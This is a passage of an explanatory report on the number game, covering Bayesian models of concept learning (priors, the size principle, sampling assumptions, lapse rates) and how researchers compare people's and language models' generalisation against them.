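# Comparing how people and language models generalise in the number game, using Bayesian models

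## The number game and the comparison it makes possible

The number game is a task from cognitive psychology for studying how people learn a concept from a handful of examples. A participant is told that a computer program produces whole numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule, sees a few of those numbers, and judges which others the program would also produce. Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the game in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999), and psychologists have since used it to test theories of human generalisation. More recently, researchers have given it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They compare the answers of people and language models with those of a Bayesian learner, a mathematical model that uses the laws of probability to weigh possible rules.

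If the program has produced only 16, most people are unsure whether it would also produce 32, 24 or 17. Each is plausible. Like 16, 32 is a power of two and 24 is a multiple of eight, while 17 is close to 16. People who also see 8, 2 and 64 overwhelmingly accept 32 and reject 24 and 17. Researchers call the numbers shown to the participant the example set. A query number is one that the participant must accept or reject.

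The four examples don't force this answer, because they also fit "even numbers" and "every number from 2 to 64". *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a teaching chapter on Tenenbaum's thesis, adds a more awkward concept that also fits, "powers of two except 32". No two of these concepts give the same set of answers to the three queries.

| Concept containing 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
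|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | yes | no | no |
| Even numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Every number from 2 to 64 | yes | yes | yes |
| Powers of two except 32 | no | no | no |

The table could go on almost indefinitely, because four examples settle the status of only four numbers, and any combination of the other 96 could logically belong to the concept. In the thesis, Tenenbaum put the number of logically possible concepts at a billion billion billion. People still largely agree, because they start with similar ideas about which concepts someone might plausibly have in mind and how the examples were chosen.

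### What a learner brings to the examples

Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the examples, leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another. "Bias" does not mean a fault here, since a learner that gave equal weight to every logically possible concept would have no grounds for preferring 32 to 17, however many examples it saw.

The Bayesian account breaks inductive bias into parts that a researcher can inspect separately. It starts from a list of hypotheses, which are candidate concepts. In the game, each hypothesis is the set of numbers it contains, so "even numbers" is a set of fifty numbers and "12 to 20" is a set of nine.

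Each hypothesis has a prior, which is the probability the learner gives it before seeing any examples. The prior reflects the learner's background knowledge. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 looks like a good candidate for another number and 1183 a poor one. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, the reverse is true. Murphy also notes that a child and a mathematics professor would bring different priors to the same examples and so reach different answers, which is one reason the subjective side of Bayesian reasoning has long been controversial.

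The likelihood is the probability of the examples if a given hypothesis is true. A program that picks at random from the fifty even numbers is unlikely to produce four powers of two in a row, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, whereas one that picks from the powers of two always will. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with cities. Someone who hears "Austin, Dallas, Houston" thinks of cities in Texas before cities in the United States, although both fit, because three Texan cities in a row would be a strange sample of the whole country. Researchers call this preference for smaller concepts the size principle. It depends on the belief that the examples were drawn from the concept. If someone had picked the numbers without regard to the concept and then labelled them, the run of four powers of two would be a coincidence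 of the picking and would not be evidence about the rule.

The likelihood counts against "even numbers", but it slightly favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two", because the four examples are more probable under a smaller set. Only the prior rules out the version without 32, since hardly anyone would think of such a concept.

The learner combines the prior and the likelihood to get the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the examples. After 16 alone, the posterior is spread over many hypotheses. The Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive demonstration for students, lists powers of four, powers of two, squares and numbers ending in 6 among the leading candidates, with short ranges around 16 further down. To find the probability that a new number fits the concept, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain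 it, so many numbers get a modest probability. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the same procedure puts nearly all the posterior on "powers of two", and the predictions are close to a plain yes or no.

### Rules and closeness

The literature on the game repeatedly contrasts two other example sets. Given {60, 80, 10, 30}, most people see multiples of ten, so they expect 20 and not 53. Given {60, 52, 57, 55}, they accept 53 and reject 20, because the examples lie close together and have no obvious arithmetic property in common. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) uses 20 and 53 as queries to introduce the game, and notes that after 60 alone it is hard to predict either number with any confidence.

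The learner who expects 20 is generalising by rule. A number either has the property or lacks it, and being near an example doesn't make it more likely to belong, so 59 is no better a candidate than 53. The learner who expects 53 is generalising by closeness. Their confidence falls gradually with distance from the examples, so 61 is fairly likely to belong, 65 is unlikely and 90 is very unlikely. In the Bayesian model, a rule concept is a hypothesis defined by a mathematical property, such as even numbers or powers of two, while an interval concept contains every number in some range.

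Psychologists usually use the broader term "similarity" for what this report calls closeness. Murphy notes that, given the single example 16, 17 is similar because it is nearby, 6 because it shares a digit, and 32 because it is also even and a power of two. Studies that fit the Bayesian model to the game represent similarity with interval concepts, which narrows it to distance along the number line. In these studies, a learner that "lacks similarity" makes little use of ranges, but it might still respond to shared digits or factors.

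Tenenbaum built the game to investigate the roles of rules and similarity in learning concepts. Many psychologists of the 1990s held that the mind has two separate systems for concepts, one that applies abstract rules and another that compares new things with remembered examples. Models that combined the two could reproduce people's judgements. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a short conference paper that followed the thesis, Tenenbaum objected that these models did not explain why people pick particular rules and measure similarity as they do, or why their judgements seem based on similarity in some situations and on rules in others, often shifting from similarity to rules as examples accumulate. Tenenbaum proposed that a single process of Bayesian inference produces both patterns. Generalisation falls off gradually when many overlapping hypotheses share the posterior probability,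 and looks like the application of a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all of it.

The larger problem behind this was how children learn words. A child hears "dog" in the presence of a few dogs and is rarely if ever told that something is not a dog, yet soon uses the word more or less correctly. In the paper *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, which shares its title with the thesis, Tenenbaum wrote that questions about how far to generalise "have puzzled many philosophers but few children". Tenenbaum admitted that the number task was artificial, but numbers were a convenient substitute for words. Adults know a great deal about them, the game has only a hundred possible answers, and a researcher can list every hypothesis under consideration, which is impossible for a word like "dog".

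### How a language model answers

When the number game was new, Tenenbaum observed in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* that people routinely learned concepts from a few positive examples, while computers rarely could. Researchers can at least give a language model the question in the same form as they give it to people. In their basic prompt, Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a computer program that produces integers up to 100, list some values it has produced, such as 64 and 96, and ask whether it will also produce 49.

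A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. Training is over by the time someone types in 64 and 96. The numbers are part of the network's input and affect how probable "yes" and "no" are as the next word, but they do not change the weights. Some models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, which becomes further input and does not change the weights either.

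Researchers call this in-context learning, in contrast to in-weights learning, which happens during training. A person who answers a long series of queries remembers the earlier ones and may get bored or try to be consistent. But a researcher can give a language model each query in a fresh prompt, so that its answer about 33 doesn't depend on its answer about 32. Because the game doesn't change the model's weights, any inductive bias the model shows must come from its training or the wording of the prompt.

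Some theorists describe in-context learning in the same Bayesian terms used for people. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats it as inference over hidden concepts. The network acquires these concepts in training, and a prompt makes some of them more probable than others. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops a similar mathematical theory and tests it on networks trained on artificial families of tasks, where the researcher knows the ideal answer. The training of commercial language models is not controlled this tightly with the number game in mind, so researchers have to test whether such a model behaves like a Bayesian learner when it sees 16, 8, 2 and 64.

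### People, language model and Bayesian learner

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares people, a language model and a Bayesian learner. All three are given the same example sets and the same query numbers from 1 to 100, so each example set yields three profiles of a hundred answers. Comparing people directly with the language model would show which numbers their answers differ on, but not why. Bazigaran and Sohn use the Bayesian learner to help explain the differences, as both a benchmark and a diagnostic tool.

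The Bayesian model provides a standard of good inference. Given a prior and an assumption about sampling, probability theory determines how much each example should change the learner's confidence. By that standard, a learner that concludes "powers of two" after seeing only 16 has decided too early, and one that still thinks "even numbers" is just as likely after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 has made too little use of the evidence.

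The usual Bayesian learner's assumptions favour people, though, because Tenenbaum based its list of hypotheses on an analysis of which numbers people judge to be alike. A language model that departs from this benchmark may be reasoning badly, or it may be reasoning well from expectations that differ from ours. The size of the departure is not enough to tell which.

The number game can help distinguish learners that give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose two learners have seen only 16, and both reject 17. One has no interval concepts, so it ignores how close 17 is to 16. The other has interval concepts but puts all its probability on the narrowest rule that fits, which is powers of four. Asking about 32 distinguishes them, because the first learner gives it a reasonable chance, since several rules contain both 16 and 32, while the second rejects it. A researcher can build both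 learners by altering one part of the Bayesian model at a time, then see which version comes closest to the language model's hundred answers and which comes closest to people's. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) takes a similar approach to a different task, in which the respondent has to gather evidence as well as interpret it, and describes people and language models with the same four parameters.

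A good fit of this kind describes a learner's answers, but not necessarily how the learner produces them. Lake and colleagues explain that Bayesian modellers start from a problem and its ideal solution, then compare that solution with behaviour. They can do this without knowing how the brain or network works. If a language model answers like a learner without interval concepts, that does not show that its network contains a list of hypotheses with the intervals missing.

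This comparison works because the number game has no answer key. Most tests of language models have one, and they produce an accuracy score, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key. That score reveals little about how the model reached its answers, and two systems that make inferences quite differently can earn the same one. In the number game, a learner who has seen 16 can reasonably answer either "yes" or "no" to 17. The evidence is too thin to decide the question, so the learner has to rely on its own assumptions, which affect the pattern of its answers. The example sets with the most obvious solutions are therefore often the least informative, because three learners could all accept 32 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 but reach that answer in very different ways.

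The lack of an answer key also makes odd patterns of answers harder to interpret, since they can have causes unrelated to how a model generalises. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* points out that researchers have to infer a system's abilities from its performance, which also reflects the demands of the task and other unrelated factors. A language model that says "no" to everything except 16 might have very narrow expectations about number concepts. It might equally have taken "Do you think it will also produce 17?" as a request for certainty, or tend to say "no" whatever the question. Varying the example sets helps because a general tendency to say "no" should persist when the model sees four examples, whereas caution about a single example should fade as more arrive.

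## Building the Bayesian learner

To compare people or a language model with a Bayesian learner, a researcher needs the learner's probability for every query number. The researcher can calculate these probabilities after choosing a list of hypotheses, a prior over that list and an assumption about how the program picks its examples. Later studies have mostly kept the choices Tenenbaum made in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, with changes of detail. Some of those details have a large effect on the predictions.

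### The list of hypotheses

The Gureckis Lab demonstration uses a list of hypotheses typical of recent work. Its 34 rule concepts are the even numbers, the odd numbers, the squares, the cubes, the primes, the powers of each number from 2 to 10, the multiples of each number from 3 to 12, and the numbers ending in each digit from 0 to 9. The list also includes every interval between 1 and 100. There are 100 intervals that start at 1, 99 that start at 2, and so on, for a total of 5,050. With the rules, that makes 5,084 hypotheses, the same number that Lake and colleagues use.

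Tenenbaum's original list had 5,083 rules. The extra one is probably a duplicate, since "multiples of ten" and "numbers ending in 0" describe the same ten numbers. Counting a set twice gives it twice the prior of any other rule.

Tenenbaum used additive clustering to decide what kinds of hypotheses to include. This statistical method finds the overlapping groups that best explain people's judgements of how similar items are. For the numbers 0 to 9, it had produced groups with a common mathematical property, such as {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, and groups of neighbours, such as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 was impractical, so Tenenbaum built the larger list by analogy. The human evidence therefore supports including both rules and intervals, but Tenenbaum chose the particular rules using his own judgement, and none of the evidence came from language models.

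Bayesian learners can differ even in how they define a familiar rule such as powers of two. The Gureckis Lab counts six powers of two up to 100, starting from 2, while Padmanabhan and colleagues count seven, because 1 is two to the power of zero. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, this choice determines whether a learner is almost certain that 1 belongs to the concept or almost certain that it doesn't. Padmanabhan and colleagues also use only 33 number properties and no intervals, so their Bayesian learner cannot generalise by closeness.

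### Sharing out the prior

Tenenbaum gave the rule concepts a total share λ of the prior probability, split equally among them, and gave the interval concepts the remaining 1 − λ. He set λ, the rule bias, to 1/2, and the Gureckis Lab's default is 2/3.

A rule bias (λ) of 1/2 favours each rule over each interval, because there are far more intervals than rules. If 34 rules share one half of the prior equally and 5,050 intervals share the other half equally, each rule gets about 0.015 and each interval about 0.0001, so a rule is about 150 times as probable as an interval before any data are seen. Giving all 5,084 hypotheses the same prior would mean setting λ to about 0.007, which would leave the rules with only 0.7% of the prior in total.

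Bazigaran and Sohn do divide the intervals' share equally. Tenenbaum thought that people expect an interval of some middling length, and so used an Erlang distribution, a curve that rises to a peak and then tails off:

P(h) ∝ (|h| / σ²) × e^(−|h| / σ)

Here |h| is the number of members in the hypothesis, ∝ means "is proportional to", and σ is the interval length with the highest prior. With Tenenbaum's σ of 10, an interval of ten numbers has about four times the prior of a one-number interval such as "just 16", and about eleven times the prior of an interval of fifty.

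### The likelihood and the size principle

Under strong sampling, the learner assumes that the program draws each example at random from the concept, with an equal chance for every member. A program drawing from the fifty even numbers has a 1 in 50 chance of producing 16, and one drawing from the seven powers of two has a 1 in 7 chance. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply. For an example set X containing n numbers, the likelihood is

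P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

Bayes' rule combines this with the prior to give the posterior:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

The sum on the bottom runs over all the hypotheses on the list and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

To make the calculation easy to follow by hand, suppose the learner considers only four hypotheses: the even numbers, the powers of two (counting 1), the squares and the interval from 12 to 20. Each has a prior of 1/4, and all four contain 16. Because the priors are equal, each hypothesis's posterior is its likelihood divided by 0.374, the sum of the four likelihoods.

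| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Posterior after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.143 | 0.38 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.100 | 0.27 |
| 12 to 20 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.30 |

The learner predicts each query number y by hypothesis averaging:

P(y belongs | X) = Σ P(h | X), over every h that contains y

The number 64 is even, a power of two and a square, so its probability is 0.05 + 0.38 + 0.27 = 0.70. The number 17 is only in the interval, so it gets 0.30. The number 32 is even and a power of two but not a square, so it gets 0.44. The number 24 is only in "even numbers", so it gets 0.05.

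Now the program also produces 8, 2 and 64. The number 8 is neither a square nor between 12 and 20, so both of those hypotheses have a likelihood of zero. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" contain all four examples, with likelihoods of 1/50⁴ and 1/7⁴, so the odds are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1, in favour of powers of two. The probability that 24 belongs falls to about 0.0004, and 32 is now certain to belong because both remaining hypotheses contain it.

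These odds build up one example at a time. After 16 they are about 7 to 1, after 8 they are 51 to 1, after 2 they are 364 to 1, and 64 brings them to 2,600 to 1. For any two hypotheses A and B that contain all the examples,

P(A | X) / P(B | X) = P(A) / P(B) × (|B| / |A|)ⁿ

This is the size principle in mathematical form. Each new example multiplies the smaller hypothesis's advantage by the same factor, so the advantage grows exponentially. The principle follows from the likelihood, without any separate preference for small concepts. Tenenbaum had already derived it for a task where each concept is a rectangle around some points on a graph and the learner must judge how far the rectangle extends.

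The size principle leads to a confident answer only when the competing hypotheses differ greatly in size. Given {16, 23, 19, 20}, the narrowest interval that fits is 16 to 23, which has eight members. The interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so four examples favour the narrower interval by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, before accounting for the priors. Many other intervals are nearly as good, so together they produce a probability that falls gradually on either side of the examples.

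The prior still has to penalise "powers of two except 32", which has six members. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, its likelihood is (7/6)⁴, or about 1.9, times that of "powers of two". If the two had equal priors, the learner would give 32 a probability below one half. If the prior for the version with the exception is a hundred times lower, that probability rises to about 0.98.

The formula also assumes that the program can produce the same number twice. If it never repeated a number, the odds in favour of powers of two would be about 6,600 to 1 instead of 2,600 to 1. This would make almost no difference to the probability the learner assigns to its answer.

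### Weak sampling

Suppose instead that someone rolls a hundred-sided die and types each result into the program, which returns "yes" or "no". The die lands on 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program returns "yes" each time. The die had the same chance of landing on those numbers whatever the concept was, so the learner finds out only that the concept contains all four.

This is weak sampling. Every hypothesis that contains the examples has the same likelihood, and because a factor common to all of them cancels out of Bayes' rule, modellers write it as 1:

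P(X | h) = 1 if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

Bazigaran and Sohn call this a binary likelihood. Using it in the four-hypothesis learner, with everything else the same, changes the predictions as follows.

| Query number | After 16, strong | After 16, weak | After 16, 8, 2, 64, strong | After 16, 8, 2, 64, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.50 |
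| 17 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two sampling assumptions differ most clearly in the row for 24. Under weak sampling, the three extra examples make 24 more probable, because they eliminate two hypotheses that exclude it and leave "even numbers" in place. Its probability would stay at 0.50 even if the program accepted all the remaining powers of two, because examples that fit two hypotheses never help a weak-sampling learner choose between them. The row for 17 shows learning that doesn't depend on the size principle, since under either assumption the new examples eliminate the only hypothesis that contains 17.

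Whether to assume weak or strong sampling depends on how the examples were selected. Participants in Tenenbaum's original experiment saw numbers chosen at random from those a program accepts, which is strong sampling, although the cover story sounds like weak sampling because it describes a program that takes a number and returns "yes" or "no". Lake and colleagues model four concept-learning tasks. They assume that the concept generates the numbers themselves in the number game, but only the labels in the other three tasks.

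The instructions given to language models can be less clear. For example, Padmanabhan and colleagues' basic prompt does not specify whether the program chose its values at random. Most people would probably assume something like a random draw. A language model that still treated 24 as plausible after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 would differ from the strong-sampling learner without contradicting the prompt.

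### Averaging over hypotheses or choosing one

Hypothesis averaging is also a choice, since a learner could instead pick the most probable hypothesis and answer as if it were true. After seeing 16, the four-hypothesis learner would pick "powers of two" and accept 32 and reject 17 with complete confidence, although it gives "powers of two" a posterior of only 0.38. The two methods differ most when the learner has seen few examples. Once it has seen all four, they give practically the same answers, because one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability.

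"Best" can mean two things here. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) learner picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which takes the prior into account. A maximum likelihood learner ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis under which the examples are most probable. The two learners always agree when the priors are equal, but they can disagree sharply on the full list because of the hundred intervals that contain only one number.

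After the learner sees 16, the hypothesis "just 16" has a likelihood of 1, higher than any other, because a program that can only produce 16 is certain to produce it. A maximum likelihood learner whose list includes one-number intervals will therefore respond to any single example by accepting that number and rejecting the other ninety-nine. If the modeller removes those intervals, the learner's best hypotheses after 16 are "15 to 16" and "16 to 17", so it has to generalise to a neighbour. Whether the learner appears capable of one-shot generalisation thus depends on a detail of the list that a reader could easily miss.

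The full Bayesian learner gives the hypothesis "just 16" a low prior, and in the Gureckis Lab demonstration its posterior is less than 0.01. If "just 16" is added to the four-hypothesis learner with the same prior as the others, it gets 0.73 of the posterior, and the probability of 64 drops from 0.70 to 0.19.

Tenenbaum's Erlang prior, which favours medium-length intervals, also somewhat weakens the learner's preference for very short ones. If all intervals have equal priors, then after the single example 16, "just 16" is ten times as probable as any interval of ten numbers that contains 16. The Erlang prior reduces that to about two and a half times. With either prior, the learner still favours short intervals when there is only one example.

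### Leaving out a rule

With the full list and a rule bias of 2/3, after seeing 16 the Gureckis Lab's learner gives 64 a probability of 0.74 and 17 a probability of 0.15. The four-hypothesis learner's 0.70 for 64 is close partly by luck, because the full learner's leading hypothesis is "powers of four", which the small one lacks. The full learner's 0.15 for 17 comes from many intervals, each with less than 0.01 of the posterior, whereas in the small example all of 17's probability came from the interval 12 to 20.

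Adding a hypothesis to the list can change the predictions even for numbers that the hypothesis doesn't contain. Suppose the four-hypothesis learner gets a fifth, "ends in 6", and all five have equal priors. The new hypothesis has ten members, as "squares" does, so after the learner sees 16 both have a posterior of 0.21. The probability of 26 rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and that of 36, which is also a square, rises from 0.32 to 0.46. Since the posteriors must still add up to 1, those of the original four hypotheses fall. This lowers the probability of 64 from 0.70 to 0.55 and that of 17 from 0.30 to 0.23.

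The full model shows the same effect. It gives 82 a probability of 0.02 and 86 a probability of 0.12, although both are equally far from any number of interest. Among the hypotheses with a noticeable share of the posterior, only "even numbers" contains 82, while both "even numbers" and "ends in 6" contain 86.

If a modeller had left "ends in 6" out of the list of hypotheses, a respondent who was thinking about final digits would seem to be making mistakes. They would accept 26 and 86 for no apparent reason and seem too doubtful about 64. The modeller might attribute this to noise or to poor use of the evidence, but the actual cause would be the missing hypothesis. Adjusting λ could not fix this, because λ only moves probability between the rules and intervals already in the list.

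No list of hypotheses can be complete, because the number 16 alone could illustrate infinitely many concepts. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) gives "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16" as examples. Most modellers would be happy to leave those two out. Rules that some respondents find natural but the modeller never thought of are a harder problem. A language model trained on a vast amount of text could have more of these rules than the students and online participants for whom psychologists designed the list.

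The rule bias, λ, also affects the small example, where giving three rules and one interval equal priors sets λ to 0.75. Raising λ to 0.9 lowers the probability of 17 after 16 from 0.30 to 0.12, while lowering λ to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.56. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, λ has no effect because these numbers eliminate the learner's only interval.

At λ = 1, however, intervals have zero prior probability, so no evidence can raise their posterior probability above zero. If the learner is given {16, 23, 19, 20}, which fits no rule on the full list, every hypothesis has a posterior weight of zero. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, so the learner can't make a prediction.

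### Allowing for noise

Bazigaran and Sohn avoid this problem by using a noisy version of the likelihood, which they take from earlier work on the game. They assume that each example comes from the concept with probability α, and otherwise is a random number from 1 to 100. The remainder, 1 − α, is the lapse rate. For a single example x,

p(x | h) = α / |h| + (1 − α) / 100 if h contains x, and

p(x | h) = (1 − α) / 100 if h does not contain x.

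The likelihood of the example set is still the product of these terms. Setting α = 1 gives the original model. With any lower value, an example outside a hypothesis counts heavily against it but doesn't rule it out.

If the examples are {16, 8, 2, 65}, a learner that doesn't allow for noise can keep only the interval from 2 to 65 and wider intervals, since no rule contains all four numbers. With a lapse rate of 0.1, the learner can treat 65 as a random example, and "powers of two" becomes about 42 times as probable as "2 to 65" if their priors are equal. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, also allow a 0.1 chance that an example is random in their versions of the number game model.

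Bazigaran and Sohn also use the same lapse rate when the learner makes its predictions. A hypothesis that contains the query number still contributes its full posterior, but one that doesn't contain it now contributes its posterior multiplied by 1 − α instead of nothing. With a lapse rate of 0.1, every query number gets a probability of at least 0.1, and a number that belongs to every plausible hypothesis still gets 1. The model can therefore account for people who occasionally say "yes" to a number that doesn't fit, but not for people who occasionally say "no" by mistake to one that does.

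Lake and colleagues apply the lapse rate to the answer alone. If the Bayesian learner's probability of "yes" is p and the lapse rate is ε, the predicted probability is

(1 − ε) × p + ε / 2

as if the respondent flipped a coin on a fraction ε of the questions. (Lake and colleagues write this lapse rate as λ, which has nothing to do with the rule bias.) With ε at 0.1, a certain "yes" becomes 0.95 and a certain "no" becomes 0.05, so slips in both directions are equally likely.

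The two versions make different claims about the respondent. A careless person who believes the program is perfectly reliable has a lapse rate in Lake and colleagues' sense. A careful person who suspects the program sometimes malfunctions should give more weight to hypotheses that miss an example, but may make no slips. Bazigaran and Sohn's single parameter covers both cases, so a lapse rate fitted with their model could reflect either kind of noise.

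### Rules built from operations

A fixed list of rules doesn't explain why it includes "powers of two" but not "powers of two except 32". One way to explain the choice is to have the learner build its rules from a small set of mathematical operations, such as addition, multiplication and raising to a power. Cognitive scientists call this kind of system a language of thought because it treats concepts as expressions that the mind builds from simpler parts.

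Each operation has a probability of use, and a rule's prior is the product of its operations' probabilities. If addition has a probability of 0.1, the prior of "three times a whole number, plus one" is a tenth of the prior of "three times a whole number", because it needs one extra addition. Long expressions therefore get small priors, as do rules with arbitrary exceptions, because stating an exception takes extra operations. The learner can also consider rules that are not on the usual list, such as 2ⁿ + 1, which gives 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65.

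The modeller must still decide which operations to allow and how probable each one is. Researchers usually choose the basic operations in advance, as Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) point out. In *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models* (2016), Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi tried to estimate the probabilities from 250,000 human ratings. Participants saw numbers such as 4, 16 and 32 and judged whether the program that generated them would also generate others, such as 8 or 9.

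Bigelow and Piantadosi use Bayesian inference at two levels. Participants infer a concept from the numbers they see, and the researcher uses their ratings to infer the prior that would have led a Bayesian learner to give the same ratings. If people readily accept 8 after seeing 4, 16 and 32, that is evidence that exponentiation comes easily to them. The model's average predictions correlated highly with people's ratings, though predictions from a strongly compositional prior didn't match some of the patterns.

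Other versions of the model differ in how flexible the prior is. Prystawski and colleagues describe two that they adapted from Bigelow and Piantadosi. One spreads the intervals' share of the prior evenly over all the intervals, and the other fits a separate probability to every rule. Lake and colleagues go further in one comparison and fit a separate prior probability to each of the 5,084 hypotheses, which makes 5,085 adjustable parameters including the lapse rate. A prior this flexible can match human judgements that a single λ would miss, but it is much harder to interpret.

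An inferred prior also depends on the rest of the model being right. Suppose a respondent follows weak sampling but considers "powers of two" 2,600 times as probable as "even numbers" before seeing any examples. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, this respondent rejects 24 just as firmly as a strong-sampling learner with equal priors. From that set alone, a researcher could not tell whether the confidence came from the prior or from the size principle. Shorter example sets can distinguish the two, because the strong-sampling learner's odds between the concepts are only 7 to 1 after 16 and grow with each further example, while the weak-sampling respondent's are 2,600 to 1 after the first number and stay there.

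## What people do, and how well the Bayesian learner predicts it

The Bayesian learner can help explain how people differ from a language model only if it predicts people's answers reasonably well. It predicted them very well in Tenenbaum's small original experiment, but does only moderately well on a much larger dataset from 2016, where some of its errors follow a pattern.

### Eight people and eight example sets

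Tenenbaum tested eight people from around MIT. According to the thesis, the instructions gave four sample concepts: even numbers, numbers between 30 and 45, powers of 3, and numbers less than 10. Two of these are rules and two are ranges, so the samples didn't suggest that either kind was more likely.

The participants then worked through eight example sets. The first two each contained a single number, 16 or 60, and came first so that the longer sets could not influence the answers to them. The other six had four numbers each. Three fit a simple rule: {16, 8, 2, 64}, {60, 80, 10, 30} and {81, 25, 4, 36}. The other three, {16, 23, 19, 20}, {60, 52, 57, 55} and {81, 98, 86, 93}, fit no simple rule, but their numbers lie close together. For each set, participants rated thirty query numbers on a scale from 1 to 7. A printed guide defined 1 as a chance of less than 5% that the program would accept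 the number, 4 as 50% and 7 as more than 95%.

After one example, people gave most numbers a probability below one half but well above zero. They slightly preferred numbers that were arithmetically related to the example or close to it. Tenenbaum reports in the conference paper that people who had seen 16 rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87, and people who had seen 60 rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43.

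After four examples, people generalised by rule or by closeness, depending on the set. On the three rule sets, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1. On the other three, the ratings fell gradually and dropped below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest or smallest example, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring examples in those sets.

The Bayesian learner reproduced both patterns, and its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.91). Tenenbaum also tried a weak-sampling learner (R² = 0.74), which did well after one example but not after four, and a maximum likelihood learner (R² = 0.47), which did well on the three rule sets but was far too cautious on the others.

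These figures come from a test that suited the learner. Tenenbaum designed the example sets to make people generalise either by rule or by closeness, and chose the thirty queries partly from the model's predictions, so that they would include the numbers to which the model gave high probability. The experiment was a good test of whether people switch between the two kinds of generalisation when the theory predicts they will, but it doesn't show how well the learner does on an arbitrary set of numbers.

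Even here, people's ratings differed from the learner's predictions in two ways. People almost never gave the top rating, 7, to a number that was not one of the examples, although the learner was certain that several such numbers belonged to the concept. Tenenbaum suggests that they may have reserved 7 for complete certainty, or that they allowed for stranger concepts because they suspected the experimenter of trying to trick them. People also treated multiples of ten as natural boundaries. After {60, 52, 57, 55}, their ratings changed abruptly at 50 and 60, and after {81, 98, 86, 93} they changed abruptly at 70, while the learner's predictions changed smoothly. Participants' descriptions of the concepts confirmed that they favoured ranges with round endpoints. A modeller could account for this preference by giving such ranges a higher prior probability.

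### A larger dataset, made mostly from rules

Eight example sets are too few to show how often the learner goes wrong. *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) contains 272,700 answers from 606 participants to a simpler question: whether or not a number was likely to belong with the examples. It covers 255 example sets of one to four numbers, with every number from 1 to 100 as a query. Padmanabhan and colleagues give an average of 12 people for each pairing of a set with a query, but the published totals imply just under 11.

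With so few answers per pair, chance noticeably affects the results. If half of all people would accept a number, the share who accept it in a random group of 11 will typically differ from 50% by about 15 percentage points. A single bar in a graph of these data therefore means little by itself, although a pattern across many queries can be reliable.

Bigelow and Piantadosi drew their example sets from 79 concepts. Bazigaran and Sohn explain that each concept came from applying a mathematical function to a basic category, such as all numbers, even numbers, squares or primes. Some functions left the category unchanged, while others were as complex as 2ⁿ + 1. None of the basic categories they list is a short range such as 20 to 30, so a set like {16, 23, 19, 20} could appear only by chance. Such sets made up half of Tenenbaum's four-number trials.

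This tilts the dataset towards rules. Lacking interval concepts would lower a learner's score less on these 255 sets than on a collection with equal numbers of rules and ranges, so an average over the whole dataset will partly hide that weakness. The participants may have adapted too, since someone who sees one arithmetic pattern after another has reason to expect one in the next set. A rule bias (λ) estimated from these answers therefore applies to people playing this version of the game, and might be lower in a version with more ranges.

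People tend to favour rules, but they can still generalise by closeness when they see only one or two numbers or don't recognise the rule. Few would guess 2ⁿ + 1 from {5, 9, 33}, for example. Bigelow and Piantadosi found both kinds of generalisation in people's answers, including concepts like "numbers near 50".

### A network that starts as a copy of the Bayesian learner

Lake and colleagues used this dataset to find out what the Bayesian learner misses. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, in two stages. Their network learned the number game from scratch and has 30 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model.

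In the first stage, the network learned to imitate the Bayesian learner. A program picked a concept at random according to the learner's prior, drew some examples from it, and trained the network to predict whether other numbers belonged to the concept. It repeated this 100,000 times. The network never received the Bayesian learner's probabilities, but approximating them was the best way to predict the answers. By the end, its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian learner's on example sets that were not in its training data.

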